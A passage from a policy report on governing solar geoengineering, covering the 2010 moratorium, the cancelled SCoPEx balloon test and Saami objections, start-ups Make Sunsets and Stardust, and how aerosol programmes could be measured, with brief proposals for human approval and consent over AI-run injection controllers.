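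The third step is crucial, and it is largely right for regional rainfall because the evidence could take decades to gather. The ecologist Wolfgang Cramer, a co-author, says that people and ecosystems would already be living with the consequences by then. This is a strong argument against deployment, and also a reason to doubt anyone who promises that research will make deployment safe.

The fact that a small release cannot prove a large programme safe is a weak reason to ban every outdoor experiment. A small release can still show that a large programme would work badly, as LOHAFEX did for iron. If aerosol particles clumped much faster than models assume, governments would want to know before anybody built a fleet. A better reason to ban small experiments is that they might create momentum, as modelling did for carbon removal. How far this applies to aerosols depends on politics and can only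 be guessed, and international law cannot settle it.

Supporters of research can also appeal to precaution. In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone measures against serious climate damage. The clause was written with emissions in mind, but it also refers to reducing the harm from climate change. People who fear warming more than aerosols will read it as a reason to study whether aerosols could help. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues answer that SRM would hide the warming, make it easier to keep emitting and leave later generations dependent on the technology. On their reading of the Paris Agreement, a large overshoot of 1.5 °C fails to meet the goal, and artificial cooling would only compound that failure.

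Dozens of climate scientists signed an open letter in 2023 that called for more research without supporting deployment. Critics of a ban also argue that if public agencies stop paying for research, the work may move to companies and armed forces, which publish less. Poor countries would then have to judge a rival's programme with little knowledge of their own. A pledge would also be unlikely to stop a government desperate enough to start injecting aerosols, especially if that government had never signed it.

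The moratorium has no means of stopping a determined state, and start-ups have released small amounts of material despite it. But a pledge can make it easier for other governments to act against a country that breaks it. If India began a programme that the United States and China opposed, those two governments could point to a decision that India had supported by consensus, and other countries would find it easier to join them. The United States would face less of that pressure because it never joined the convention.

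There is a position between the two camps. In 2013 the legal scholar Edward Parson and the physicist David Keith proposed a moratorium on interventions above a certain size, together with a much lower limit below which research could go ahead. They set the limits at about a hundredth and a millionth of a watt per square metre. De Bolle and Kolemen's figures imply that a steady injection of one tonne of sulphur a year exerts about 0.0000008 watts per square metre, so the limits come to roughly:

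0.01 ÷ 0.0000008 = 12,500 tonnes of sulphur a year

0.000001 ÷ 0.0000008 = 1.25 tonnes of sulphur a year

The conversion is crude, but it shows that the 2010 decision lacks a limit in tonnes, which would let an official tell from a cargo's weight which rule applied. The campaigners would still object that a harmless quantity of sulphur can start a harmful programme, and a limit in tonnes cannot resolve that objection.

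### Suspending AI control

Governments could agree to pause AI-run aerosol injection without settling whether anyone should inject aerosols at all. The pause would need a tighter definition than the 2010 moratorium gave "geoengineering". It should apply to software that sends orders to aircraft without a person approving them. AI could still be used for forecasting and advice, and researchers could still test AI controllers in climate models. If people were ever running aerosol injection themselves, researchers could also have an AI calculate what it would have done and compare that with what the people did. The work would no longer count as research once the software's output began to change what is released.

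Checking would be harder than it was at sea. A sampling aircraft may find extra sulphate in the stratosphere, but inspectors could not tell from the particles whether a person or a program chose the amount. They would need the operator's software, its logs and the record of who approved each flight, and they could not depend on governments to volunteer them. Signed orders would be weak evidence that a person made the decisions if officials approved hundreds of orders without reading them.

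The terms of the pause should also state which body can lift it, which tests the AI must pass first, and when both will be reviewed. Otherwise the pause may last indefinitely because nobody is responsible for ending it, or lapse because people stop paying attention. The London framework is a good model for the tests, particularly its rule that nobody who profits from a project may shape its design.

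Governments gave up very little in 2010. They suspended methods that nobody was using and exempted carbon capture, in which some of them had already invested. A pause would be harder to agree once an AI had been running injections for ten years, because its operator would have staff and contracts to defend, and few people might remember how to do the work without the AI. Governments should therefore agree to the pause before the first flight. They should also bring it into force at once, because a rule about a distant danger can easily go unratified, as the London amendments show.

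## SCoPEx, a cancelled experiment and the question of consent

The 2010 moratorium allowed small experiments, and a team at Harvard University spent about ten years trying to carry one out in the stratosphere but never released any particles. In 2021 they planned a balloon flight from northern Sweden only to test the equipment, and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected. Its vice president accepted that the flight itself carried little risk, but the council opposed it as a first step towards a technology it did not want anyone to develop.

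### Two kilograms of calcium carbonate

David Keith and Frank Keutsch led SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, which Harvard researchers first proposed in 2014. The Keutsch Group described a balloon that would carry instruments to about 20 km and release between 100 g and 2 kg of material, starting with calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. Airboat propellers would stir the material into a column of air about 1 km long and 100 m wide. The balloon would then move back through the column at walking pace to measure the particles, the light they scattered and the chemistry of the surrounding air. The team hoped to follow the same air for more than 24 hours, which an aircraft could not do.

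Sulphate destroys ozone and heats the stratosphere, and early research suggested that calcium carbonate would do less of both. But the stratosphere contains no natural calcium carbonate, so nobody knows how it would react there. The group also thought gaps in existing models might make geoengineering "look too good", and wanted measurements to correct the models.

The release would have been tiny beside the 10 million tonnes or so that 1 °C of cooling would take each year:

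2 kg ÷ 10,000,000,000 kg = 1 part in 5 billion

If the team had used sulphate instead, it would have released less than an airliner does in one minute of flight. SCoPEx's planned release also weighed about 600 times less than the limit below which Parson and Keith wanted research to proceed freely. The Keutsch Group concluded that the experiment could not affect biodiversity and so did not breach the moratorium. This is convincing as a judgement of the physical risk.

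### From the committee to the cancellation

Harvard appointed an outside advisory committee in 2019, five years after the first proposal. The committee reviewed the project's safety, scientific merit, finances and legal compliance, and planned how to consult the public. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024), a former chair writes that the committee could not influence choices the team had already made. Outsiders saw it as an afterthought, and some accused Harvard of creating it to justify the project. Talati, who co-chaired it in its last two years, also thinks it started too late but considers its framework a good model for later experiments.

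The committee could only advise. Harvard's leaders would make the decision, and the research team promised not to fly without the committee's recommendation.

Before releasing anything, the team needed to test the new balloon platform. An American company had dropped out, so they turned to the Swedish Space Corporation, a state-owned company that has launched balloons near Kiruna since 1974. The test would carry no particles and no equipment for releasing them. The site was attractive partly because the balloon would probably land where very few people live, a sensible safety precaution. But Kiruna is in the Saami homeland. The writer Naomi Klein later argued that looking for empty places to experiment repeats a colonial habit of treating indigenous land as if it belonged to nobody.

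*Dimming the midnight sun?* (Oksanen, 2023) reports that the Saami Council learned of the flight from campaigners in February 2021. Later that month, the council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee. *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* (Kahn and Levien, 2021) quotes the letter's complaint that the team had booked the flight without talking to the Swedish government, Swedish researchers or the Saami. Keith disputed part of this, saying the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the government, and pointed out that the state owns the launch company. He did not claim to have approached the Saami before they objected.

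The letter also criticised the committee's draft plan for public engagement. Under the draft, no research project should have to answer questions about whether geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions or who would govern its use. Those were the questions the council most wanted to raise. The council asked for such research to wait until there was full global consensus that it was acceptable.

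On 31 March the committee recommended suspending equipment flights in Sweden until it had consulted people there, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. The researchers had offered to meet the Saami Council after it raised concerns, but the council declined. Its vice president, Åsa Larsson-Blind, explained that a meeting would be treated as a negotiation, as if a few adjustments could make the tests acceptable. Oksanen writes that Indigenous groups have often found that "consultation" means hearing about a decision somebody has already made, and that their best chance of stopping a project is to say no early.

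The committee had expected a delay until 2022. Its consultation in Sweden never took place, and the Saami Council later gathered more than 30 indigenous organisations behind a letter asking Harvard to end the project. *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's official statement by Shaw and Stock, says that the researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work. The SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) dates this to "late 2023". Keutsch announced on 18 March 2024 that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. The Saami objection stopped the flight, but it was probably not the only reason the project ended, since Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, attribute the cancellation to several technical problems as well as public engagement.

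### Testing the project's legitimacy

A decision-maker has legitimacy when those affected have good reason to accept its authority. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf traced legitimacy to two sources, the participation of those affected and the quality of the results. Vivien Schmidt later added a third, the fairness and openness of the decision-making process in between.

SCoPEx did worst on participation. Nearly everyone on the committee was an American citizen or lived in the United States, and the Saami heard about the flight from a third party. Oksanen describes a cloud-brightening experiment at the Great Barrier Reef that did better. Its researchers obtained the consent of the local Manduburra organisation and took along one of the organisation's observers. But consent also depends on who speaks for a community. Only one of the two Haida councils on Haida Gwaii approved the 2012 iron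 release, and many Haida rejected it.

The process was fairer. The team named its funders, the committee worked in public, and when the committee recommended a suspension, the team accepted it. The main weakness was that the committee wrote the rules after the project had started, and its draft left out the objectors' main concern.

The experiment harmed nobody and produced no measurements. The committee left a framework that others can use, but Keith said that if the researchers tried again, "we won't be open in the same way". The committee's former chair calls that a real danger because it would push research out of public view.

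The Oxford Principles, which academics drew up for a British parliamentary committee in 2009, give a more specific test. Most later proposals for governing geoengineering research borrow from them.

| Principle | What happened with SCoPEx | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate geoengineering as a public good | Key staff promised not to file patents | Private donors paid for part of the research |
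| Involve the public in decisions | The committee wrote a plan for engagement | Nobody consulted the Saami before arranging the flight |
| Disclose research and publish results | The team published its plans and funding sources | It had no results to publish |
| Assess impacts independently | An outside committee reviewed the project | Harvard appointed it, mostly from one country |
| Set up governance before deployment | Nobody was planning deployment | The principle does not say what must come before research |

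Under the second principle, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and, ideally, obtain their consent in advance. The principle does not settle whether a balloon carrying no particles affects a reindeer herder below. If only physical effects count, it almost certainly does not. But the herder and nearly everyone else on Earth have a stake if research makes deployment more likely.

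SCoPEx exposed a gap in the fifth principle. Harvard met it easily because nobody was deploying anything, but the committee still arrived too late. The committee concluded that governance should be in place long before researchers finalise their plans. Scientific American reports that the committee also recommended starting engagement as early as possible, involding social scientists, not assuming what local people's concerns will be, and planning how to respond to those concerns. This is good advice, but a team could follow all of it and still go ahead despite a community's objection.

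### SPICE in Britain and the salt spray in Alameda

A British project had run into similar trouble a decade earlier. SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) planned to pump 150 litres of water through a hose attached to a balloon 1 km up. In 2024 a University of Washington team sprayed sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, without announcing it publicly beforehand.

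| | SPICE | SCoPEx test flight | Alameda |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would release | 150 litres of water | Nothing | Sea-salt mist, under 100 tons a year |
| When local people could learn of it | Months before the test | About four months before the flight, from campaigners | When spraying began, from the press |
| Who could refuse | The public bodies funding it | Harvard and the launch company | The city, as landlord |
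| When it ended | May 2012, before the test | March 2024, before any flight | June 2024, after spraying had begun |

SPICE had the best arrangement for stopping a project. The funders set five criteria, including public engagement, and would pay for the outdoor test only if the team met them. An independent panel advised on whether it had. More than 50 organisations signed a petition against the test, and the funders delayed it. The team also discovered that somebody had applied for a patent on the delivery method before the project began, although the team's members had agreed not to profit from the results.

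SPICE's leader, Matthew Watson, explained the cancellation in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed news* (2012). The team needed time to consult people about the patent and about governance, but the test was meant to inform computer models within the same project, so it lost value with every month of delay. Postponing it would have meant cancelling it. When a team waits until the equipment is ready before consulting people, it has a strong reason to keep the consultation short.

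The organisers in Alameda did keep quiet, because they feared critics would stop them. Jinnah and Dove say that city staff had given permission, but the City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* records the council's complaint that researchers had not notified the city or the public. Local officials evidently did not know the full scope of the work. Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reports that the city halted the spraying and hired experts, who found "little to no risk" to residents or wildlife. City staff recommended letting the experiment continue, perhaps with air monitors, but the council voted unanimously to end it.

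The council's power came from its lease on the pier, which had nothing to do with the climate. Hiar (2024) notes in *Geoengineering faces a local vote with global consequences* that the elected council of a community of 77,000 was due to discuss a new roof for a senior centre at the same meeting. Residents had a fair complaint about secrecy, but neither a lease nor a balloon-launch contract is a sensible basis for deciding whether the world should study geoengineering. A richer or more determined team could also have moved elsewhere, and Keith's team did consider moving its test to the United States.

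### What people in poorer countries think

Jinnah and Dove trace the history of SRM governance from 2006 to 2024 and find that scientists and others in a few rich countries largely drove it. The GeoMIP modelling project, for example, includes almost two dozen groups from North America, Europe, Asia and Australia, but none from Africa or South America. The main exception is the Degrees Initiative, which has supported more than 170 researchers in 22 developing countries.

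Surveys suggest that people in poorer countries view geoengineering more favourably than people in rich ones. In the largest, published in 2024, Chad Baum and colleagues questioned 30,284 people, about 1,000 in each of 30 countries. Respondents in the Global South expected more benefit from solar geoengineering and supported it more than those in the North. They tended to be younger and to feel more threatened by climate change. They also worried more that solar geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions and spread the risks unfairly between rich and poor countries. Jinnah and Dove cite earlier work that found Mexicans generally more open to SRM than people in the United States and Britain.

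These answers are weak evidence of consent, because most people know little about geoengineering and a survey gives them only a few minutes to think about it. People raise more conditions in longer conversations. In 2018 Wylie Carr and Laurie Yung published interviews with people in the South Pacific, sub-Saharan Africa and the North American Arctic. Most were willing to consider geoengineering, but reluctantly and only under strict conditions. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe, 2015) describes British focus groups that doubted anyone could predict its effects.

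Governments in the Global South have been much warier than the surveys suggest. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, Djibouti, speaking for the African countries, warned of severe and perhaps existential risks, although the group also proposed a scientific panel with balanced regional membership. Mexico deplored experiments that had gone ahead without the consent of states, indigenous people or local communities. Jinnah and Dove read this as a sign that Mexico's opposition depends on consent and is not absolute. Neither Harvard nor the campaigners could therefore have inferred that the Global South was on their side, because they had not asked in a way that would settle the question.

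### The particles and the path

Legal Planet's *Solar Geoengineering and Public Engagement Trolling* (2021) argues that a safe test should not have to wait for local consent. Sweden is one of the countries least vulnerable to climate change, and its people faced no more danger from SCoPEx than people in southern Africa did. If geoengineering could save lives, most of them would be in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, where nobody was consulted about the delay. The essay also raises the problem of how to tell when a consultation is sufficient, and suggests that some campaigners demanded procedures because they could not win an open argument against research.

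This is partly right. A request for consultation is misleading if no consultation could satisfy the people making it. As soon as the flight was called off, some of the groups that had called for engagement said that no engagement could resolve their objections. The Saami Council was more candid. It complained that nobody had consulted it, but also said that it opposed these tests anywhere.

In *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, O'Loughlin and Visioni would judge each experiment by its rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency. SCoPEx would probably have done well by those criteria. But they assume that research into solar geoengineering should continue, which the Saami Council denied.

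Larsson-Blind called the flight "a piece of the puzzle" in developing solar geoengineering. She objected to where the research led, so calculating the effects of two kilograms of chalk could not answer her. The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann raised a similar concern in 2025, warning that even small trials might develop technology for somebody else to deploy. Keith himself had once said that many experiments with trivial environmental effects "have non-trivial implications", and that a few years of debate would be healthier than rushing ahead. Stilgoe concludes from SPICE that size limits like Parson and Keith's cannot settle such disputes.

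The objection applies most strongly to SPICE, which was testing a way to deliver particles. SCoPEx chose a balloon partly because a real programme would use aircraft, and its results might have weakened the case for calcium carbonate. Successful flights could still have built momentum for solar geoengineering, as modelling did for carbon removal.

The non-profit SilverLining, which helped to fund the Alameda study, had suggested a way to separate the two issues in its *Comment on proposed governance framework for Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment*. It argued that the public should help decide whether to invest in geoengineering and whether to use it, but should not have to rule on every study. It is better to have the argument over those broader decisions than over individual experiments. But no global forum exists for it, so objectors targeted the experiments,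 which were all they could stop.

Requiring the whole world's consent for each balloon flight would amount to a ban, because any country could withhold it. A fairer arrangement would let a broadly representative body approve or refuse a research programme as a whole, including its aims and the results that would stop it. Small experiments inside an approved programme would then need only safety checks, public notice and the agreement of the people where they take place. Some opponents would still object, but they would have had a chance to defeat the programme before anyone built the equipment.

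### Consent before training

Developers of an AI-run programme would make many of its most important choices long before launch, including the climate data and simulation used to train its controller and the targets set for it. Changing some of these later would require retraining it. If the developers consulted people only when the aircraft were ready, they would repeat Harvard's mistake, with far more at stake than a balloon flight. A body representing the affected regions should therefore be able to refuse the programme before training begins, and again before anyone connects the controller to real aircraft. It should control the money for each stage, as SPICE's funders did, so that a refusal stops the work.

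## Make Sunsets and Stardust, companies that moved before the rules

The Harvard team prepared for ten years and released nothing. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide over Mexico without telling the Mexican government, and it soon began selling the cooling to the public. Stardust Solutions, a much richer company, is not known to have released any of its own particles. But in April 2026 it published requirements that it thinks every SRM system should meet, including its own, and governments that want to buy or regulate the technology may use that document as a starting point.

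### A gram of sulphur dioxide for ten dollars

Luke Iseman and Andrew Song founded Make Sunsets with $750,000 from two venture capital firms, according to E&E News' *Startup halts geoengineering operation in Mexico*. They sold "cooling credits" for $10 each. For each credit, the company promised to release at least one gram of material into the stratosphere, which it said would offset the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year.

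A rough check suggests that a gram does less than that. About 1,150 billion tonnes of the carbon dioxide people have emitted is still in the air, and it exerts about 2.3 watts per square metre. De Bolle and Kolemen's figures imply 0.0000008 watts per square metre for each tonne of sulphur injected a year, and half the weight of sulphur dioxide is sulphur:

one tonne of carbon dioxide = 2.3 ÷ 1,150 billion = 2 trillionths of a watt per square metre

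one gram of sulphur dioxide = 0.0000005 × 0.0000008 = 0.4 trillionths of a watt per square metre

On these numbers, the buyer gets about a fifth of the advertised cooling, and only if the balloon bursts high enough. The credit's one-year limit is a bigger problem, because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that the buyer would have to renew the credit every year for centuries.

Make Sunsets told US regulators in 2025 that its balloons had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide, according to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. At the Royal Society's figure for cooling per ton from the Pinatubo eruption, that would cool the planet by about two billionths of a degree, too little for any thermometer to detect. Researchers told Michigan Public (2024) that a measurable effect would take far more material and probably special aircraft.

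Make Sunsets is also a small business. It claims to have launched over 200 balloons and sold more than 200,000 credits by November 2025, according to *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, by the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor. At $10 each, the credits would have brought in $2 million. But Green Prophet put the company's revenue for May 2025 at $9,414 and its spending at $40,135, so it probably sold most of the credits for much less. The company was still launching balloons in February 2026, and in December *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported that it had 13 months of cash left.

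### An announcement in Mexico and at least three state bans

In January 2023, E&E News reported that the Mexican government said it would forbid solar geoengineering experiments on its territory and halt them where necessary. The government complained that Make Sunsets had given no notice and obtained no consent from it or nearby communities. American officials later described the company as banned in Mexico, but the announcement was a statement of intent, and the Mexican government does not appear to have followed it with a law. The announcement still drove the company to move its launches to Nevada and California. It may hurt scientists more than Make Sunsets, because it covers solar geoengineering experiments of any kind.

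The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has regulated sulphur dioxide as an air pollutant since 1971. In a letter of 14 April 2025, the agency told Iseman and Song that it was evaluating whether the Clean Air Act applied to them (EPA, 2025). It used its power to demand information and gave the company 30 days to answer. In a press release the next day, it promised further action "as necessary" (EPA, 2025). In November 2025 the agency was still reviewing the company's answer.

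Federal law offers little else. A 1972 act requires people who modify the weather to report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which cannot forbid anything. Hester and Segall (2026), in *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, cite an official audit's estimate that 78 per cent of initial reports contained at least one error. They conclude that no federal agency has clear authority over SRM. So nobody has established whether the American launches break federal law.

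State legislators have been more active. Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 against SRM, weather modification or both, while SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026) counts 37 states. Tennessee enacted a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana did in 2025. There may be a fourth, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* reports that one of 70 bills in the latest session became law, but SRM360's *Beyond the Ban* (2026) counts three.

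Florida made some of these activities a felony, with fines of up to $100,000. Public airports there must file monthly reports on aircraft that might carry weather-modification equipment, and residents can use a state website to report anything suspicious they see in the sky. Hester and Segall found no documented violations, because nobody had ever carried out the banned activities in Florida.

Make Sunsets is only partly responsible for the American state bills. Many of them draw on the "chemtrails" theory, the false belief that aircraft trails contain chemicals sprayed by the government or some hidden organisation. Tennessee's statute, quoted in Serrano's *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law*, includes the claim that the federal government "may conduct geoengineering experiments". The start-ups probably gave believers a real example to point to.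 Aton (2026), in *Iowa considers criminalizing cloud seeding, geoengineering*, links the growing number of state proposals to companies entering the field. The evidence that a tiny release can provoke a sweeping ban is therefore strong for Mexico and much weaker for the American states.

Broadly worded bans cause problems of their own. Some of the American bills could in theory criminalise researchers who run climate models, and five of the states that have proposed or passed bans also run cloud-seeding programmes. Hester and Segall would instead require a permit for releases above a set amount and leave indoor research alone. Parson has praised their proposal, which is close to his and Keith's idea of size limits. A state permit could not protect people downwind in another country, but officials would at least know what to look for.

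### Seventy-five million dollars and a secret particle

Stardust is an American-Israeli company led by Yanai Yedvab, a nuclear physicist who spent three decades in senior posts at Israeli national laboratories and research organisations. It has raised $75 million since 2023. That is nearly 65 per cent of all investment in geoengineering companies, according to E&E News' *Betting on climate failure, these investors could earn billions*. Stardust is seeking patents and hopes to win government contracts to make, spread and monitor its particles.

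Stardust's timetable has varied. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) describes a 2023 presentation that offered investors full global deployment as soon as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. Stardust says the presentation is out of date. *SRM Governance Horizons* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2025) reports that the company aims to have a deployable system by 2030. Yet *Reading the Signals*, by the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), quotes Stardust's own policy paper as stating that "SAI deployment is premature" and notes that the company calls itself an "option builder".

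Stardust can consistently hold that nobody should deploy yet while preparing to do so itself. But its investors get their money back only if it eventually finds a customer. In 2025, Politico's *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months* reported that the company was already lobbying American lawmakers.

For its first few years, Stardust kept its particles secret and made outside scientists sign nondisclosure agreements before they could study them. The 2023 presentation also mentioned low-altitude outdoor experiments with "test particles". According to SRM360's *Stardust* tracker page, the company said these were checks of measuring equipment, using commercial materials such as the white smoke from air shows. Stardust reportedly planned to test its own particles inside jets at 18 km, drawing in stratospheric air so that nothing would escape, but it has no current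 plans for outdoor tests, according to later reports.

In May 2026 Stardust released six papers and revealed that its particles are half-micrometre spheres of amorphous silica, a common food additive. A second version has a core of calcium carbonate, the material Harvard had wanted to test. Stardust hopes both versions will heat the stratosphere less than sulphate does and react less with the gases there.

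In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, several independent scientists said that some of the work was good but the safety claims were premature. Keith liked the research on coatings but thought Stardust was still a few orders of magnitude short of spreading the particles well enough for practical use. He also thought a new material carries more unknown risks than sulphate. Ali Akherati, who models aerosols at Reflective, noted that Stardust had measured the chemistry at room temperature. He expects that in the stratosphere, sulphuric acid will condense on the particles until their surfaces behave like sulphate, which would bring back the problems they were designed to avoid.

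### What Stardust would require

Six weeks before it revealed the particles, Stardust published *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*. Its central idea is controllability, meaning that the operator should at least be able to produce a chosen pattern of forcing, measure it and change it quickly, since nobody can predict exactly how the climate will respond.

| Subject | What Stardust proposes |
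|---|---|
| Adjustment | Significant changes in forcing within a month, in bands of 20° of latitude |
| Accuracy | Forcing within 10 per cent of the prediction, averaged over a month and about 1,000 km |
| Balance | Each hemisphere's forcing controlled to within 0.2 watts per square metre |
| Starting | A gradual ramp-up, with pilot phases of up to about 0.3 watts per square metre |
| Stopping | Forcing down by about two thirds a year after the last flight and negligible after five |
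| Phasing out | A controlled reduction over "years to a decade" |
| Ozone | A change of at most 1 Dobson unit, about a third of 1 per cent, in the near-global average |
| Heating | At most 1.5 °C in the tropical lower stratosphere |

Many of these are sensible. If the models are right, an error of 0.2 watts per square metre between the hemispheres would move the tropical rain belt by only about 0.2° of latitude, or 20 km. A regulator can check a number like that.

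Stardust's researchers also acknowledge that while laboratory work and small releases can show whether a particle is toxic or damages ozone, an experiment too small to affect the climate can't show what a global programme would do to it. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues argue for non-use from the same premise, whereas Stardust concludes that operators should start small, watch closely and adjust.

But the ability to adjust the forcing monthly helps only if the operator knows which way to adjust it, and the company itself says natural variability can hide the regional effects for years to decades.

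The pilot phase is also large enough that most people would call it deployment. Its 0.3 watts per square metre is 30 times the level above which Parson and Keith proposed a moratorium, and slightly more than de Bolle and Kolemen's sulphur programme would exert after ten years of growth. Stardust makes the figure sound modest by comparing it to the sun's natural 11-year cycle.

The time allowed for phasing out looks too short. At the pace Parker and Irvine suggest, a decade is enough to phase out only 0.2 °C of cooling, so the 0.8 °C programme from earlier sections would need forty years. A system that can wind down over ten years could presumably do so over forty, but a safety standard ought to require that it can.

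The ozone limit of 1 Dobson unit has a different weakness. Stardust acknowledges that this is slightly below what present instruments can detect as a trend, so nobody could yet reliably tell whether a programme had kept to it. The proposal also leaves for later how certain a regulator should be that a system complies, and how anyone would verify it. The company has separately suggested tagging particles so that others can trace them.

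### Marking its own work

The requirements suit Stardust's product. They limit heating and rule out particles that react in the stratosphere, and a large sulphate programme would struggle to meet either requirement. Sandro Vattioni, who studies solid particles at ETH Zurich, thinks the company puts too much weight on surface chemistry, which he does not consider one of sulphate's most critical drawbacks. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026), in which Stardust described its particles, cites the company's own requirements paper first. Daniele Visioni objected to comparing particles under rules set by the company that would gain most if its own particle won.

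Stardust's requirements can be defended. Scientists worried about ozone and heating long before the company existed, and Harvard chose calcium carbonate for the same reasons. If Akherati is right about sulphuric acid, Stardust's own particles might fail its test, so the company has not simply written the rules to favour itself. Developers also have knowledge of their systems that regulators need. In SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, Marianna Linz, Reflective's head of research, said many of the requirements were reasonable, though she called some of the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

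The more serious complaint is that Stardust chose the thresholds, made the product and produced most of the evidence about it. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Stardust calls its accompanying principles a voluntary code of conduct. Shuchi Talati, who runs DSG, responded that a company cannot define safety by its own standards and "then self-certify that they meet them".

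Yedvab replies that governments will decide whether, when and how to use the technology, and that Stardust is giving them the information to do so. The proposal likewise makes governments responsible for setting and enforcing safety requirements. This is right in principle, but it assumes that governments can check what the company tells them. The EPA spent at least six months reviewing one start-up's answers about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide. A ministry with no laboratory or model of its own would probably base its decision on the developer's numbers.

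Stardust's pledge to wait for governments binds only Stardust. Just Security's *As Solar Geoengineering Enters its Startup Phase* calls the pledge encouraging but warns that competitors may not feel so constrained. DSG is now working with the American Geophysical Union, the Natural Resources Defense Council and others on independent research standards, but Stardust published first.

### Reykjavik, October 2026

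People working on these questions met twice in Iceland this autumn. At the Arctic Circle Assembly, at least six sessions touched on SRM, and participants asked how Arctic communities could influence research before plans were under way. A few days later, more than 250 people attended the Global Risk and Stabilization Summit, organised by Renaissance Philanthropy's climate emergencies programme. Before the summit, Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026) wrote in *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026* that they hoped the field would agree on shared priorities. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported that the field was growing more confident but was still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

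DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions* describes real momentum and pressure from some participants to speed up research with fewer constraints. The organisers had offered to pay travel costs, but people from the Global South and climate-vulnerable communities were a small share of those present. Questions of authority and consent were less prominent than at the Assembly. DSG campaigns for stronger governance and could be expected to notice this, but its account fits the other evidence that companies and donors are moving faster than the public bodies that would have to judge their work.

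### Setting the test before anyone has a product

A start-up that let an AI steer a few balloons would have no measurable effect on the climate, but governments might respond by banning AI from climate research. They can reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand what size of release and what degree of AI control need a permit. They should also pay independent researchers to write safety tests for AI controllers before any company has one to sell. Leading AI developers published their own safety frameworks before any law required them to, and a developer of climate controllers would probably do the same if no standard existed.

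## Measuring the aerosol layer and tracing who released it

Independent safety tests are useful only if someone other than the operator can measure the results. For an aerosol programme, measuring them is fairly easy in the stratosphere and very hard on the ground. In May 2026 a group with close ties to Stardust proposed that governments base their agreements on what they can measure in the stratosphere, and that manufacturers tag every batch of particles so others can trace it.

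### From the aircraft to the harvest

An aerosol programme affects people through a chain of causes:

injection → aerosol layer → forcing → climate → local harm

People care most about the end of the chain, but each step brings in more influences that have nothing to do with the programme.

A large aerosol layer stands out clearly from natural variation. In *Investigating the ability of satellite occultation instruments to monitor possible geoengineering experiments*, Lange, Niemeier and colleagues (2025) simulated the release of 1 million tonnes of sulphur a year over the equator. Once the layer had stopped growing, its optical depth was around 0.01, compared with natural variation of around 0.001.

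Forcing is harder to measure directly, because clouds, greenhouse gases and much else also affect the radiation that leaves the Earth. In *From Particles to Policy*, which sets out the May proposal, Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) put the aerosols' share at 0.1 to 1 watt per square metre. The total is 100 to 250 watts per square metre, and satellites can measure it in any one region only to within 2 or 3. It is easier to measure the layer and calculate the forcing from that. Seven million tonnes of the particles this group has in mind would exert a forcing of about −1 watt per square metre in the stratosphere.

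Rainfall is much harder again. A simple formula gives the number of years before a change in a region's average rainfall exceeds twice the uncertainty that natural variation leaves:

years needed = 4 × (typical yearly variation ÷ change in the average)²

If rainfall typically varies by 15 per cent from year to year, a 10 per cent reduction caused by the aerosols takes 9 years to detect, and a 5 per cent reduction takes 36 years. These estimates are optimistic because they assume we know how much rain would have fallen without the aerosols. A farmer's losses also depend on irrigation, seeds and prices.

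Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, asked how soon climate records would reveal which injection pattern was in use. They used simulations of five patterns, all starting in 2035 and aiming for 1 °C above the pre-industrial temperature. They trained a statistical program to recognise the patterns from yearly temperature, rainfall and sea ice, then tested it on simulations not used in training. It could reliably tell the patterns apart only after 8 to 14 years. In its best year it was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

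Global temperature alone could not distinguish the five programmes, because all of them held it at the same level. Data from any single region helped little, so a country with only its own weather records would struggle to work out what the operator was doing. The study used one climate model and three simulations of each pattern, so the exact dates are uncertain. Petchetti and Visioni cite earlier work in which cruder differences appeared sooner. A similar computer program could identify within about two years which of seven latitudes an uncoordinated actor had used.

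Anyone measuring the aerosol layer would know much earlier, because particles released over the equator form a different pattern from particles released at 60° north and south. This is a strong reason to check a programme near the start of the chain, even though the harm occurs at the end.

### What instruments can detect today

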